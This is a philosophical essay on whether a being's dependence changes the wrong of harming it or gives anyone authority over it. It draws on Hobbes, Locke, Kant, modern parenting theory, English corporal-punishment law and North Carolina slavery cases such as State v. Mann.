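# Dependence, Harm and Control: Whether Needing Others Changes What Is Owed to a Being

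## The two questions and the terms they need

A being is dependent when it needs another's continued action or restraint to live or to meet its basic needs. Every human being starts life dependent, most become dependent again for a time through illness or age, and some always are. Two questions about dependence recur in moral philosophy and law. Does a being's dependence make it less wrong to harm it, more wrong, or wrong in a different way? And does keeping a being alive, making it or owning it give anyone a right to control it? People have had to answer both questions about infants, slaves, patients kept alive by another person's body, people with profound cognitive disabilities, domesticated animals, and the Native American nations that United States judges described as wards. Philosophers now also ask them about persons whom someone might create as servants.

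The two questions are easy to confuse because "she cannot live without him" can be used to argue both that he may treat her as he likes and that he must decide for her. Those conclusions need different support. Most people think it gravely wrong to hurt a seven-year-old, and also think that her parents may send her to bed. As Jaworska and Tannenbaum point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a child can have the highest moral standing and adults may still overrule her for her own good. Conversely, someone may think that a wild rabbit matters rather little and still find it absurd to claim that anybody has a right to its obedience.

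### Harm, wrongs and moral status

To harm a being is to make it worse off than it would otherwise have been, while to wrong it is to breach a duty owed to that being itself. Either can happen without the other. A candidate who wins a job fairly leaves her rival worse off but wrongs nobody. A landlord who enters a tenant's flat without permission wrongs the tenant, even if the tenant loses nothing and never finds out.

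A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that one can wrong it. A vase has no moral status, so smashing it wrongs at most its owner. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), when an agent harms a being that has moral status, the act is bad in at least one respect, whatever the reasons for it. The first question is whether dependence changes this basic wrong of harm.

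Philosophers disagree about what gives a being its status, including whether its relations to others can. An intrinsic property, such as the capacity to feel pain, is one that an exact duplicate of the being would share wherever it was. A relational property, such as being someone's child or needing someone's care, depends on other things or people.

### Ann, Ben and Carl

Suppose that Ann and Ben are the same age, have the same kind of mind and can expect equally long and healthy lives. They differ only in that Ben needs insulin, which only Carl supplies. An exact duplicate of Ben would also have diabetes, because it is intrinsic, but he would not depend on Carl if he lived in a house with a machine that made insulin. Diabetes is a stock example of an illness that creates dependence on medication, and *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds 2012) uses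 it that way.

Carl might break Ann's arm. He might break Ben's arm. Or he might stop handing over the insulin.

Breaking one arm seems as wrong as breaking the other. The injuries are equally painful and take equally long to heal, and in each case Carl breaches a duty he owes to the injured person. Anyone who thinks the wrongs are unequal has to explain how the insulin makes one more or less serious, and there are four possible explanations.

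Dependence might increase the harm. With his arm in plaster, Ben may fumble his injections, or he may be too frightened of Carl to come for the next vial, so the blow would harm him more than it harms Ann. But the same blow would also harm Ann more if she were a violinist. On this reading, the greater harm explains the extra wrong, and dependence is one of many things that can make a harm greater. This explanation may not apply to killing. Jaworska and Tannenbaum describe a view, taken from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, that killing a young person and killing an old one are equally wrong, although the young person loses far more.

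Dependence might instead settle who bears a duty. Everyone in town has a duty not to break Ben's arm or Ann's. But a duty to get insulin to Ben would fall on Carl in particular, because only Carl has any. The political philosopher Robert Goodin built a general account of special duties on this idea. Carl's duty would not imply that Ben matters more than Ann, since she would have the same claim on Carl if she developed diabetes.

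Or dependence might add a further wrong. Ben has arranged his life around Carl's reliability. If Carl breaks Ben's arm to extort a higher price from him, Carl commits assault and extortion and also betrays Ben's trust. A passing thug who broke Ben's arm would commit only the assault. The entry on moral status in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker case. A parent has at least two reasons not to kill his child, one that anybody would have because of the child's status and one that comes from being the parent. Killing his own child might therefore be worse than killing a stranger's, even though the two children have the same moral status. Jaworska and Tannenbaum conclude that one should never infer a being's status simply from how wrong an act against it is. This warning matters here because betrayal or a larger harm could explain people's special outrage at cruelty to the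 helpless at least as well as a special status could.

The last candidate is that dependence alters moral status itself. Ben might count for less than Ann, or for more, because he lives only as long as Carl goes on supplying him. To isolate this claim, we can imagine that a stranger who has never heard of Carl breaks Ann's arm and Ben's, that both arms heal equally well, and that nobody's trust is at stake. If the stranger still wrongs Ben less than Ann, or more, only a difference in status is left to explain it. That difference would affect what everyone owes Ben, not only what Carl owes him. It would also depend on Ben's surroundings, so his status would change on the day somebody installed the insulin machine in his kitchen, although nothing in him had changed. This result is odd but not incoherent, and a philosopher who thinks that relations can ground status might accept it.

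Ben's dependence affects the basic wrong of harming him only if it changes his status. Ann and Ben can still count equally if there is a larger harm, an assigned duty or a betrayal.

### Withholding the insulin

If Carl stops the supply and Ben dies of diabetes, Carl has not touched him, but Ben is worse off than he would have been had Carl continued. The question is whether Carl made him worse off or let it happen. Philosophers distinguish doing harm, such as pushing a swimmer's head under water, from allowing it, such as failing to pull a drowning swimmer out. Many of them think that doing harm is much harder to justify.

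Withdrawing help is hard to classify as killing or letting die. McMahan (1993) proposed a test in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*. Someone lets another person die if he stops providing aid that still needs further contributions from him, but kills if he removes aid that is complete, already working and able to continue by itself. Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrate the test's appeal. In one, a man learns that his accountant is about to sign away a tenth of his income to save the people of a distant village, and he telephones to stop it. He seems to let the villagers die. In the other, a firefighter has set up a net beneath a man falling from a burning building, and the man's enemy removes it. The enemy seems to kill him.

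On McMahan's test, Carl lets Ben die if he fails to bring next month's vials. If he pours away the vials he delivered to Ben's kitchen last month, he probably kills Ben, since those vials needed nothing more from Carl. One could argue, though, that a vial is not yet working until Ben injects it. Timothy Hall gives a firmer reason for treating the two acts differently. He holds that the morality of denying someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to it, and the vials in the kitchen are Ben's. If an insurer has already paid Carl for next year's supply, the undelivered vials are arguably Ben's as well.

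Letting someone die can be wrong, as when parents fail to feed their children. James Rachels imagined two men, Smith and Jones. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones comes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied to such cases that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns what it takes to justify an act, and that an unjustified letting die can be just as bad as an unjustified killing. That seems the most useful way to think about Carl. Needing the insulin himself might justify his stopping the supply, but it could hardly justify his breaking into Ben's kitchen. Dependence gives Carl a way to end Ben's life by inaction, which he does not have with Ann. Whether it also changes what Ben is owed remains open.

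### Vulnerability

Vulnerability is a broader concept than dependence. To be vulnerable is to be liable to be harmed in given circumstances. Formosa, in *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics*, treats it as a relation between someone or something susceptible to harm, a particular harm, and its source, which can be a person or a tsunami. He also points out that people are vulnerable to attackers on whom they do not rely for love or food. Ann is vulnerable in this way to being hit by Carl, though she depends on him only in the thin sense that everyone depends on the people nearby not to attack them.

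Rogers and colleagues sort vulnerability by its source, and allow that the kinds overlap. Inherent vulnerability comes with having a body, needs and attachments, and it varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. In their example, a family whose house has flooded recovers in weeks if it has insurance and government help, but may never recover without them. Both kinds can be dispositional, meaning potential, as everyone would starve without food, or occurrent, meaning actual, as when a person faces life-threatening hunger. Ben's diabetes is an inherent source of vulnerability, and his having a single supplier is a situational one.

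They call the third kind pathogenic. It arises when a morally defective relationship or institution creates new vulnerability or deepens existing vulnerability. One of their examples is the sexual abuse of people with cognitive disabilities by their carers. Attempts at protection can also have this effect, and they cite the Australian government's 2007 emergency intervention in the Northern Territory, which the government presented as a way to protect Aboriginal children. Something similar could happen to Ben. Suppose the town council, worried about him, appoints Carl as his guardian and gives Carl control of Ben's money and front door. Ben would then have fewer ways to get away from Carl than he had before the appointment.

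Rogers and colleagues blame such results partly on the label "vulnerable". Once officials have applied it to a group, they readily assume that its members cannot decide for themselves, and this leads to unjustified paternalism. So even a strong duty to protect Ben does not settle whether anyone may control his life.

### What a right to control would be

Power is the ability to make another do or suffer something. Carl has a great deal of power over Ben. Authority, or a right to control, is a moral or legal entitlement to direct another or decide for them. Older writers call it "dominion". A robber with a gun has power but no authority.

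The word "right" is used for several different relations, which the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld separated early in the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* illustrates three of them with everyday examples. A walker on a beach has a liberty to pick up a shell, which means only that she has no duty to leave it alone. An employee has a claim to her wages, because her employer owes her a duty to pay them. A ship's captain can order a midshipman to scrub the deck, and the order gives the midshipman a duty he did not have before. Hohfeld called the captain's position a "power", but "authority" is a safer word because "power" can also describe what a robber has.

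None of these implies the others. Two walkers may both be at liberty to take the same shell, and the slower one has no complaint if the other gets it first. Perhaps Carl is at liberty to stop supplying insulin, and he may have a claim to payment for what he has supplied, but it would not follow that Ben has a duty to obey him. Carl can threaten to stop unless Ben obeys, but this shows only how much power he has. Showing that Ben has a low moral status would not help Carl either, because that status would be the same in relation to everyone and would not single out Carl as Ben's master.

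Three more terms describe forms that control can take. Ownership is a bundle of rights to use a thing, exclude others from it, sell it and sometimes destroy it. These rights have limits even for ordinary objects. The owner of a computer, for example, may not use it as a weapon. Fiduciary authority is authority that someone holds for the benefit of the person subject to it, and loses by using it for other ends. Domination is exposure to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if the other never uses it. Even if Carl is kind and has not missed a delivery in twenty years, Ben may still watch what he says in front of him. An enforceable contract and a second supplier could end the domination, but Ben would still depend on others because of his diabetes. Formosa likewise reads Kant as holding that freedom from domination by others does not require independence from them.

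What could turn Carl's position into authority? There are at least six possible grounds.

- **Ability.** Carl can make Ben obey. The argument would have to be that power, if there is enough of it, becomes authority without any help.
- **Benefit conferred.** Ben would be dead without Carl. He may owe Carl gratitude or money, and somebody has to explain how a debt of either kind becomes a debt of obedience.
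- **Creation.** If Carl had made Ben, as a father or as an engineer, he could say that Ben owes him his very existence. Ben could repay a loan; it is hard to see what would discharge this.
- **Purchase.** Carl might have bought Ben, or bought a right to his labour. A sale passes on only what the seller had, so purchase always needs an earlier title that rests on something else.
- **Consent.** Ben might have agreed to follow Carl's orders. How far that binds him depends on what he faced if he refused, and on whether he can change his mind.
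- **A duty of care.** If Ben were seven and fought every injection, Carl could not keep him alive without overruling him. Authority on this ground would be fiduciary. It would reach as far as the care required and would shrink as Ben learned to look after himself.

These grounds would support very different amounts of control. A duty of care could never entitle Carl to sell Ben, but buying Ben, if it gave Carl any right over him, presumably would. A person can also claim authority on one ground and exercise it as though he had another. For example, a guardian might take charge of a boy for the boy's own good, then hire him out and keep the wages.

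## Infants and the authority of those who keep them alive

A newborn dies within days if nobody feeds it, and most people now take this as a reason to protect it. Several major philosophers also concluded that whoever begets or feeds a child may command it almost without limit. Some added that a parent cannot, strictly speaking, wrong the child.

### The child as part of the father

In book V, chapter 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that a father cannot be unjust, in the strict sense, to his young child. He contrasts justice between citizens, who live under a common law and share in ruling, with a man's dealings with what is his own. In his view, a man's slave is like a part of him, and so is his child until it reaches a certain age and becomes separate. Aristotle reasons that nobody chooses to harm himself, so nobody can be unjust to himself.

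In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that a father should rule his children for their good, as a king rules subjects, whereas a master rules a slave mainly for his own. He therefore does not let fathers do as they please. His argument that a father cannot be unjust to his child, because the child is like a part of him, also applies only to the father. A neighbour who breaks the child's arm has not harmed a part of himself, so the argument leaves room to call that an injustice. It therefore does not give the child a lower moral status, which would reduce what everyone owes it.

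The argument fails when it compares harming one's child to harming oneself. Aristotle rules out injustice to oneself because nobody chooses to harm himself, but people do choose to harm their children. Some Greek parents left unwanted newborns outdoors to die, and Aristotle recommended a law against rearing deformed ones. When a father breaks his son's arm, the son feels the pain. Thomas Aquinas, who accepted much of Aristotle's account in the thirteenth century, held that a son belongs to his father as a son but is also a separate human being, and that there can be justice towards him as a human being.

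In *Patriarcha*, published in 1680 after his death, the English royalist Sir Robert Filmer argued that a man becomes his father's subject simply by being born. He claimed that Adam had a king's power over his children, including the power of life and death, and that kings now hold the same fatherly power. Filmer wanted to show that nobody has ever been free by nature, so that no people could claim to have set up its king by agreement. He therefore had to base a father's power on begetting, because basing it on the child's agreement would have assumed the natural freedom he was trying to refute.

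### Hobbes on the mother and the infant

Thomas Hobbes also gave parents absolute power, but he denied that it could come from begetting. In *De Cive* (1642) he complains that earlier writers treated "what I beget is mine" as self-evident, although the meaning of "father" does not include "lord". Begetting also takes two people, and in chapter 20 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes argues that a child cannot obey two masters. He rejects the reply that the man should rule because his is the better sex, since men do not always exceed women in strength or prudence by enough to settle the matter without a fight.

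He therefore starts from the state of nature, a condition with no government or marriage laws, in which people may do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive. The argument has five steps.

1. The newborn is in its mother's power before it is in anyone else's. She may feed it or "expose" it, that is, abandon it, and according to *De Cive* she may rightly do either.
2. If she feeds it, it owes her its life.
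3. People submit to others in order to stay alive.
4. We should therefore suppose that everyone promises obedience to whoever has the power to save or destroy him.
5. So we should suppose that the infant has promised to obey its mother, and she has dominion over it. If she abandons it and a stranger brings it up, the dominion is the stranger's.

Hobbes says that the parent's right comes from the child's consent, just as he traces a conqueror's right to the consent of the conquered.

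The resulting power is as large as a sovereign's and extends to the child's own children and grandchildren. In the *Elements of Law*, the earliest of the three books, Hobbes lets whoever brings up a child sell it, pledge it as a hostage or kill it for rebellion. *De Cive* adds that a parent cannot injure a child who is in his power, where "injury" means a breach of right. Hobbes thought that nobody can injure a willing person, and that a servant who has submitted his will to a master has agreed in advance to whatever the master does. He held that children are no less subject to their parents than servants are to their masters. A parent can still harm a child, and can still break the law of nature and answer to God for it, but this does not wrong the child, who has no complaint of its own.

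On this account the infant never has a claim against its mother. Before she feeds it, she may abandon it, because nobody has claims against anybody in the state of nature. Once she has fed it, the infant has no claim because it has supposedly promised to put up with whatever she does.

### Can an infant promise?

In 1652 Filmer objected to Hobbes's *Leviathan* that he did not understand how a child could consent, or give any sign of consenting, before the age of discretion, though everyone agreed that it owed obedience before then. Hobbes supplies the premise for this objection in chapter 26, where he says that there is no law over children or madmen, any more than over animals, because they never had the power to make a covenant or to understand its consequences.

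Hobbes could reply that he only "supposes" the promise, perhaps meaning that the infant would promise if it could. Anyone who had to choose between obedience and starvation probably would. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning what it was worth, that does not oblige them to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Or perhaps the child promises later, when it is old enough to understand what its mother has done for it and chooses to stay. That would be real consent, but the mother would have had no authority during the years when the child needed her most, and an eight-year-old who understood the terms could refuse them.

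A more promising comparison is with a surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim. The surgeon presumes the patient's consent, and most people accept this because the operation is for the patient's good. The presumption covers only what serves that good, so the surgeon cannot also presume that the patient has agreed to be her servant for life. If a mother may presume her infant's consent in the same way, she may wash it while it screams and carry it out of a burning house, but she may not sell it. Presumed consent of this kind gives her fiduciary authority, which is much less than Hobbes needed.

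Hobbes did argue for the larger promise. In *Of the Power of Fathers*, a chapter of the *Elements of Law*, he reasons that if feeding a child did not bring a promise of obedience, people would be wiser to let their infants die than to live later in danger from them or subject to them. In *De Cive* he makes the same point about the mother, arguing that nobody would give life to another person so that he could grow strong and become an enemy.

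At most, this explains why a mother in such a dangerous world would want a promise, but it does not show that she got one. She also needs much less than Hobbes gives her. A promise never to attack her would protect her, and her son could keep it while living where he liked and marrying whom he liked. Hobbes justifies the larger demand by saying that any two people are enemies unless one obeys the other. That is hard to believe of mothers and their grown sons, even without a government.

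The argument would also apply well beyond infants. Carl, the only supplier of Ben's insulin, has the power to save or destroy him every month. If that power were enough for us to presume that Ben had promised to obey, he would owe Carl obedience in everything because he had nowhere else to go. But the lack of an alternative ordinarily makes people doubt that a promise binds.

### Locke: authority from the duty of care

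John Locke wrote the first of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) to refute Filmer. He denies that fathers make their children in any sense that could support a claim to own or kill them. To give life to something, he says, one would have to design its organs, fit them together and put a living soul into them. He challenges any father who thinks he has done this to list the parts of his child's body that he made and explain what they are for. Most fathers, he adds, think only of their own desire when they conceive a child. Locke holds that God makes the child. He allows that someone who could make a living creature might have some claim to destroy it, but he thinks no human being can make one.

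Even if begetting a child gave a title to authority over it, the mother would have at least an equal share, since she nourishes the child out of her own body for months. In "Of Paternal Power", chapter 6 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke suggests that the phrase "paternal power" had misled people. If royalists had called it "parental power", they would have had to admit that two people held it jointly, which would have made it look like a poor model for a monarchy.

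Filmer had also cited peoples who sold or abandoned their children as evidence that fathers had the right to do so. Locke answered with a report from a history of the Incas about people who fattened and ate their children. By Filmer's reasoning, this practice would prove that fathers had a right to eat their children.

Locke argues that adults are free because they can understand the law they live under and direct themselves by it. An infant cannot do this yet, so somebody has to decide for it. The law of nature, he says, obliges parents to preserve, feed and educate their children, which they could not do without the power to direct them. He concludes that parents' power "arises from that duty", and he compares a child's subjection to swaddling clothes, which support a baby and come off as it grows.

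The limits on a father's power follow from its source. The power is temporary, and in the English law of Locke's day it normally ended at twenty-one. It does not extend to the child's life, or to property that the child has earned or received from others. A father can pass much of it to someone else by apprenticing his son. He loses it if he stops caring for the child, and a man who takes in an abandoned child has as much of it as a natural father.

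Hobbes would have agreed about who rules the abandoned child, since he too gives the power to whoever raises the child. But he thinks the child owes obedience in return for its upbringing, and remains subject to the parent as an adult unless released. Locke separates gratitude from obedience. A grown child owes its parents honour and support for life, and owes more to parents who took more trouble. A king, for example, owes his mother honour even though she is his subject. On Locke's view, a man can owe a benefactor more than he could ever return, even life itself, without giving the benefactor any right to make laws for him.

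The argument from duty to power is convincing in the simplest cases. Anyone who has to keep a two-year-old alive must be allowed to grab her when she runs towards a road. It is less clear how much more power the duty justifies. A duty to educate a child does not settle whether her parents may choose her religion, or why they should educate her rather than more capable adults down the street. Locke could say that God had assigned them the job. He worried little about abuse because he thought God had made parents so tender that they would seldom be too harsh, but even a tender parent dominates a child if nobody checks his power.

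English judges eventually adopted much of Locke's view. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), a mother challenged official guidance that let doctors give contraceptive advice to girls under sixteen without telling their parents. She lost in the House of Lords by three votes to two. Lord Fraser said that parents' rights to control a child exist for the child's benefit, and that only the parents' duties justify them. Lord Scarman added that the parents' right gives way once the child understands enough to decide for herself.

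### Kant: the parents' debt

Hobbes thought that a child owes its parents for its life, but Immanuel Kant thought that the parents owe the child. In section 28 of the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argues that because parents bring a person into the world without that person's consent and on their own initiative, they incur an obligation to make the child content with its condition, as far as they can. The child has a right to their care from birth, without doing anything to earn it. Parents may not destroy the child as if they had made it or owned it, nor may they abandon it to chance.

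The parents' authority follows from this obligation. In the next section Kant says that they have a right to manage and educate the child until it can support itself, and that they cannot then charge it for the cost of its upbringing. They may ask for gratitude, but this is a duty of virtue, which nobody can enforce. Their right against outsiders resembles a right to a thing. If someone else takes the child, they may take it back, even when the child does not want to come. Kant insists that this does not make the child their property.

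Kant can hold that parents owe their child care without claiming that birth is a harm. This matters because one might object that parents have nothing to make up for, since nobody could have asked the child beforehand and most people are glad to be alive. A man who carries a sleeping stranger on to his boat for a pleasant cruise has to feed her until they reach land, even if she enjoys the trip, because he made her need him and she had no say in it. The comparison is imperfect, since the stranger existed before the cruise and had somewhere else to be. Seana Shiffrin, a contemporary philosopher, defends a similar view without relying on Kant's idea of freedom. She argues that creating a child imposes serious burdens on it as well as bringing it benefits, and that the parents are responsible for those burdens.

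Kant's account explains why the duty to care for a child falls on the two people who conceived it, which Locke attributed to God. It has trouble explaining the duties of adoptive parents, who did not create the child's need. Robert Goodin argues that a special duty falls on whoever is best placed to protect someone. His view accounts for adoption easily, but it is less able to explain why a father who has fled abroad still owes his child anything. The two accounts can be combined by holding that those who create a dependent being owe it care, and that others can take over this duty.

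Kant did not extend the protection to every child. Later in the same book he discusses a mother who kills a baby born outside marriage. He says such a child has crept into the commonwealth like smuggled goods, so the commonwealth can ignore its existence and therefore its destruction. This is hard to reconcile with section 28, where being a person is enough to give a child a right to care, whether or not the parents are married.

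### Whose interests justify parents' rights?

Few philosophers now defend Filmer's or Hobbes's conclusions. The current debate is about whether parents' rights rest only on the child's interests or also on the parents' interests.

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defend a dual-interest view in *Family Values* (2014). Children need a close, continuing relationship with a small number of adults who love them and have authority over them, and many adults have a strong interest in raising a child. Brighouse and Swift think nothing else can replace raising a child, because no other relationship combines such intimacy with such responsibility for somebody who did not choose it and cannot leave. The adult's interest is in doing a fiduciary job well, so it does not justify sacrificing the child. It does mean that a parent who does the job adequately may keep it even if someone else would do it better.

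The resulting rights are fairly modest. Parents may read bedtime stories, share their enthusiasms and take a child to their church, since a close relationship would be impossible if they had to hide who they are. Brighouse and Swift do not think this gives parents a right to buy their child an advantage over other children through expensive schooling, or to shape the child's values however they like.

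Anca Gheaus rejects the part of this justification that appeals to parents' interests. In *The Best Available Parent* (2021) she argues that nobody may sacrifice a child's interests to satisfy an adult's wish to raise one, and that the right to parent a child should therefore go to whoever would serve that child best. How people think about other fiduciaries supports her view. A court that appoints a guardian for a man with dementia does not pass over the best candidate because a worse one would find the work more fulfilling. The man cannot consent, and neither can an infant. If authority over an adult who cannot consent has to serve that adult, Brighouse and Swift need to explain why authority over a child may partly serve someone else.

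The worst problem for Gheaus is that her principle seems to let officials take a newborn from competent, loving parents and give it to a couple who would be slightly better at raising it. If only the baby's interests count, the first couple have no complaint of their own. Gheaus replies that a baby is normally born already in a relationship with the woman who carried it, and that this relationship deserves protection. She also denies that parents may shut other caring adults out of the child's life, which makes it less important who is named the parent. Her reply helps the mother more than the father, and it does little for a baby carried by a surrogate.

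Brighouse and Swift can account for the maternity ward case more easily. They can add that children have no claim to the best possible upbringing, just as patients have no claim to the best surgeon in the country. But they must then say how large a loss to the child an adult's interest can justify, and it is hard to see what would determine this. On either view, parents have no right to use a child only for their own profit. The views differ on who should hold authority over the child and how far an adequate parent may fall short of the best.

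### The law of hitting children

In England, a parent who slaps a child in his care may have a common law defence that he would not have if he slapped an adult or someone else's child. In 1860 a judge described the power behind it at the trial of Thomas Hopley, a schoolmaster who had beaten a boy to death. He said that a parent, or a teacher to whom the parent had delegated authority, could inflict "moderate and reasonable" corporal punishment. Hopley had gone far beyond that, and the jury convicted him of manslaughter. Husbands and masters once had similar powers. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, wrote that the old law had let a husband give his wife "moderate correction", as a man might correct his apprentices or children. Today only parents and people who stand in a parent's place still have such a power.

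Parliament narrowed the defence of reasonable punishment in 2004. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, explains that the change followed *A v United Kingdom* (1998). A jury had acquitted a man who beat his young stepson with a garden cane, and the European Court of Human Rights held that English law had failed to protect the boy. Section 58 of the Children Act 2004 now bars the defence when the charge is wounding, grievous or actual bodily harm, cruelty to a child under sixteen, or strangulation or suffocation. It also bars the defence in civil cases where the child has suffered actual bodily harm.

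The defence of reasonable punishment remains available only for common assault, which can include a smack that leaves no real injury. No statute defines "reasonable". According to Child Law Advice's *The law on smacking children*, whether a smack is reasonable depends on the circumstances, including the child's age and the nature of the smack. Parallel Parliament's *Children* (2024) reproduces an answer in which the education minister Stephen Morgan told the Commons that prosecutors' guidance allows the defence only for the mildest physical punishment.

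The Children's Commissioner's *Equal protection from assault for children* (2025) objects that children in England are the only people whom the law does not fully protect from assault and battery. The exception rests on the parent's authority rather than on a lower moral status of the child, since a mother may lawfully give a smack that would be a crime if a stranger gave it. In another respect the law is harder on people who look after children than on strangers. The offence of child cruelty under the Children and Young Persons Act 1933 covers neglecting, abandoning and exposing a child, and only someone with responsibility for the child can commit it. Hobbes allowed a mother in the state of nature to expose her infant, but under the Act she could go to prison for doing so.

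If a parent's authority comes from the duty of care, a smack, like any other use of that authority, has to be for the child's good. Locke thought it could be and included chastisement among a parent's powers. Evidence now suggests otherwise. Researchers at University College London followed 19,000 children born in the UK between 2000 and 2002. MyJoyOnline's *Smacking children could lead to lower GCSE grades, study suggests* reported in June 2026 that children whose parents had smacked them were 5.7 percentage points more likely to miss five pass grades in the exams that English pupils take at sixteen, and a third more likely to engage in risky behaviour at fourteen. The study was observational, so other differences between the families may explain some or all of this. Ellie Lee, a family researcher who supports the campaign against a ban, called the results plausible but warned against looking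 for single causes. She also argued that children need boundaries and that adults have to back them up.

Her second point does not by itself justify smacking, since parents can enforce a boundary in other ways. And if the researchers are right that smacking does no good, the duty of care cannot justify it even when it does little damage. A defender of smacking would then have to say that parents may hit a child for some reason other than the child's benefit.

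Scotland restricted the defence in 2003, and its full ban took effect in 2020. A Welsh ban followed in 2022. Thirtyone:eight (2025), a charity that advises churches and other groups on safeguarding, says children in both countries now have the same legal protection from assault as adults. The Welsh Act abolishes the defence for any battery carried out as a punishment. Parents in Wales may still use the force that caring for a child requires, such as pulling her away from a fire or holding her still to dress her, because the lawfulness of such acts never depended on a right to punish.

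In England, campaigners have sought the same change through the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to abolish the defence, but the Commons never voted on it, according to The Christian Institute's *Govt refuses to give green light to smacking ban in England*. In January 2026, peers tried a milder amendment that would have required ministers to publish a response to the Welsh government's review of its ban, according to Humanists UK's *Peers press UK Government to act on smacking ban in England* (2026). That failed too, and the bill became law in the spring without it.

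The government's stated reasons concern the harm that enforcement can do, and have little to do with a parent's right to hit. In March 2026 the minister Josh MacAlister, in a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Children* (2026), said that the state should not intervene in family life when children are "safe, loved and well supported". A child's dependence does increase the harm of enforcement, since prosecuting a mother can hurt the child who needs her. But this is a weaker argument for keeping the defence, because police and prosecutors can decline to pursue trivial cases, as they do with trivial assaults on adults.

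The defence still stands in England in late 2026. In a Lords exchange in June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Children* (2026), one peer asked whether a defence of reasonable restraint might replace it. The minister answered that parenting support and reforms to social care would protect children better than a new law, and that changing the law was "not our priority".

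## Slaves and the claim that force or purchase gives a right

English judges treated a parent's power to punish as a means to the child's good, and limited it on that ground. In 1829 the Attorney General of North Carolina asked the state's Supreme Court to put a similar limit on the power of slaveholders, and the court refused.

The case concerned a woman named Lydia. Her owner, Elizabeth Jones, was an orphan and a minor, so she had a guardian. According to ANCHOR, an online history of North Carolina, the guardian hired Lydia out to John Mann in 1828. During the year of hire, Mann tried to punish Lydia for a small offence. She ran, he called on her to stop, and when she kept running he shot and wounded her. The trial judge told the jury that a cruel and disproportionate punishment was a crime if the man who inflicted it had only hired the slave. The jury convicted Mann of assault and battery,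 and he appealed.

### Judge Ruffin's reasoning

Thomas Ruffin, in *The State v. John Mann*, reversed the conviction. He treated the hirer like an owner, reasoning that both want the slave's services and so need the same power to compel them. He then asked whether an owner could commit a crime by beating his own slave. As far as he knew, nobody had ever prosecuted an owner for it, and he took this as the best evidence of how much power the community thought masters needed.

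The Attorney General had compared masters with parents, tutors and the masters of apprentices, all of whom may use moderate force and no more. Ruffin answered that there was "an impassable gulf" between the cases. A parent prepares a child, born to equal rights, for a life among free people, mainly by teaching and with moderate force only as a support. A slave works for the master's profit and can never own anything. Ruffin thought that nobody could persuade a slave that he had a natural duty to live like this, or that it would make him happy, because even the most stupid person would know it was untrue. He therefore concluded that only unlimited power over the slave's body would make him obey, and that "the power of the master must be absolute". He also thought that courts could not start deciding which punishments were excessive, because a slave must believe that there is no appeal from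 his master.

Ruffin owned slaves, but he did not claim that any of this was just. He wrote that, as a principle of moral right, "every person in his retirement must repudiate it", meaning anyone who thought about it in private. He added that if judges asked which of the master's powers were rightful, they would probably find that none were.

Ruffin therefore argues that if slavery is to continue, masters must have absolute power. Someone who accepts this can conclude that slavery should end, and abolitionists reprinted parts of the opinion across the northern states. Harriet Beecher Stowe, the author of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, respected Ruffin's candour, according to NCpedia's *State v. John Mann*. But it is doubtful that slavery required absolute power. As ANCHOR points out, courts had already found hirers guilty of brutal attacks on slaves, and slavery had survived those verdicts.

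Ruffin gives masters as much power as the purpose of that power requires, much as Locke does for parents. But Locke starts from a duty to the child, whereas Ruffin starts from the master's profit, and wanting a profit does not entitle anyone to whatever would produce it.

### Where the courts drew a line

Five years later the same court heard the case of Will, a slave who had broken a hoe in a quarrel with the slave foreman and gone to work elsewhere. NCpedia's *State v. Negro Will* reports that the white overseer, Baxter, took a loaded gun and went after him. Will ran, and Baxter shot him in the back. Baxter and several slaves then chased and caught Will. In the struggle Will cut Baxter with a knife, and Baxter died of the wound.

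The court held that Will was guilty of manslaughter, not murder. Justice William Gaston accepted that Will had no right to run from a whipping. But he thought that any man with ordinary feelings would be seized by terror or resentment if someone shot him and hunted him down, and the law treats a killing in such a state as less than murder. The prosecution argued that the shot could not count as provocation, because the law let a master do anything to a slave short of killing him, and Will had survived. Gaston replied that, by this reasoning, Will would have killed Baxter in a moment of human weakness if Will died of his wound, but would be a murderer if he recovered.

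In *State v. Hoover* (1839), John Hoover appealed against a death sentence for murdering Mira, a woman he held as a slave. For four months, late in her pregnancy and after she gave birth, he had beaten her with clubs and iron chains, burned her, underfed her and sent her out to work in bad weather without enough clothing. He claimed that she had stolen turnips and tried to burn down his barn, but the only evidence was what she had confessed while he whipped her. Ruffin, by then Chief Justice, upheld the sentence. He repeated that courts could not, in general, question how severely a master punished, but he set one firm limit, that a master "must not kill." He reasoned that treatment like Hoover's could not pass for correction, so the authority to correct a slave did not cover it.

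A judge in *State v. Reed* (1823) had already explained why the limit should fall there. The law gave the master the slave's services and the means of enforcing them, and he could get those services without power over the slave's life. So the law protected the slave only where this took away nothing the master needed. On this reasoning, a master could inflict great pain if it made people work.

### What ownership changed

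A stranger who shot Lydia would have committed a crime, as the court had held in an earlier case. Mann did not commit a crime by shooting her, and Jones would not have either. If Lydia had died, any of the three could have been tried for homicide. If the shot had lamed her for life, Ruffin left open the possibility that Jones could claim damages from Mann for the loss in Lydia's value, but nobody would have owed Lydia herself anything.

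Ownership thus determined whom the State could punish, what it could punish them for, and who could collect compensation. But Lydia would have felt the same pain and lost the same blood if a stranger had shot her, and she was not a party to the agreement that supposedly gave Mann his power over her.

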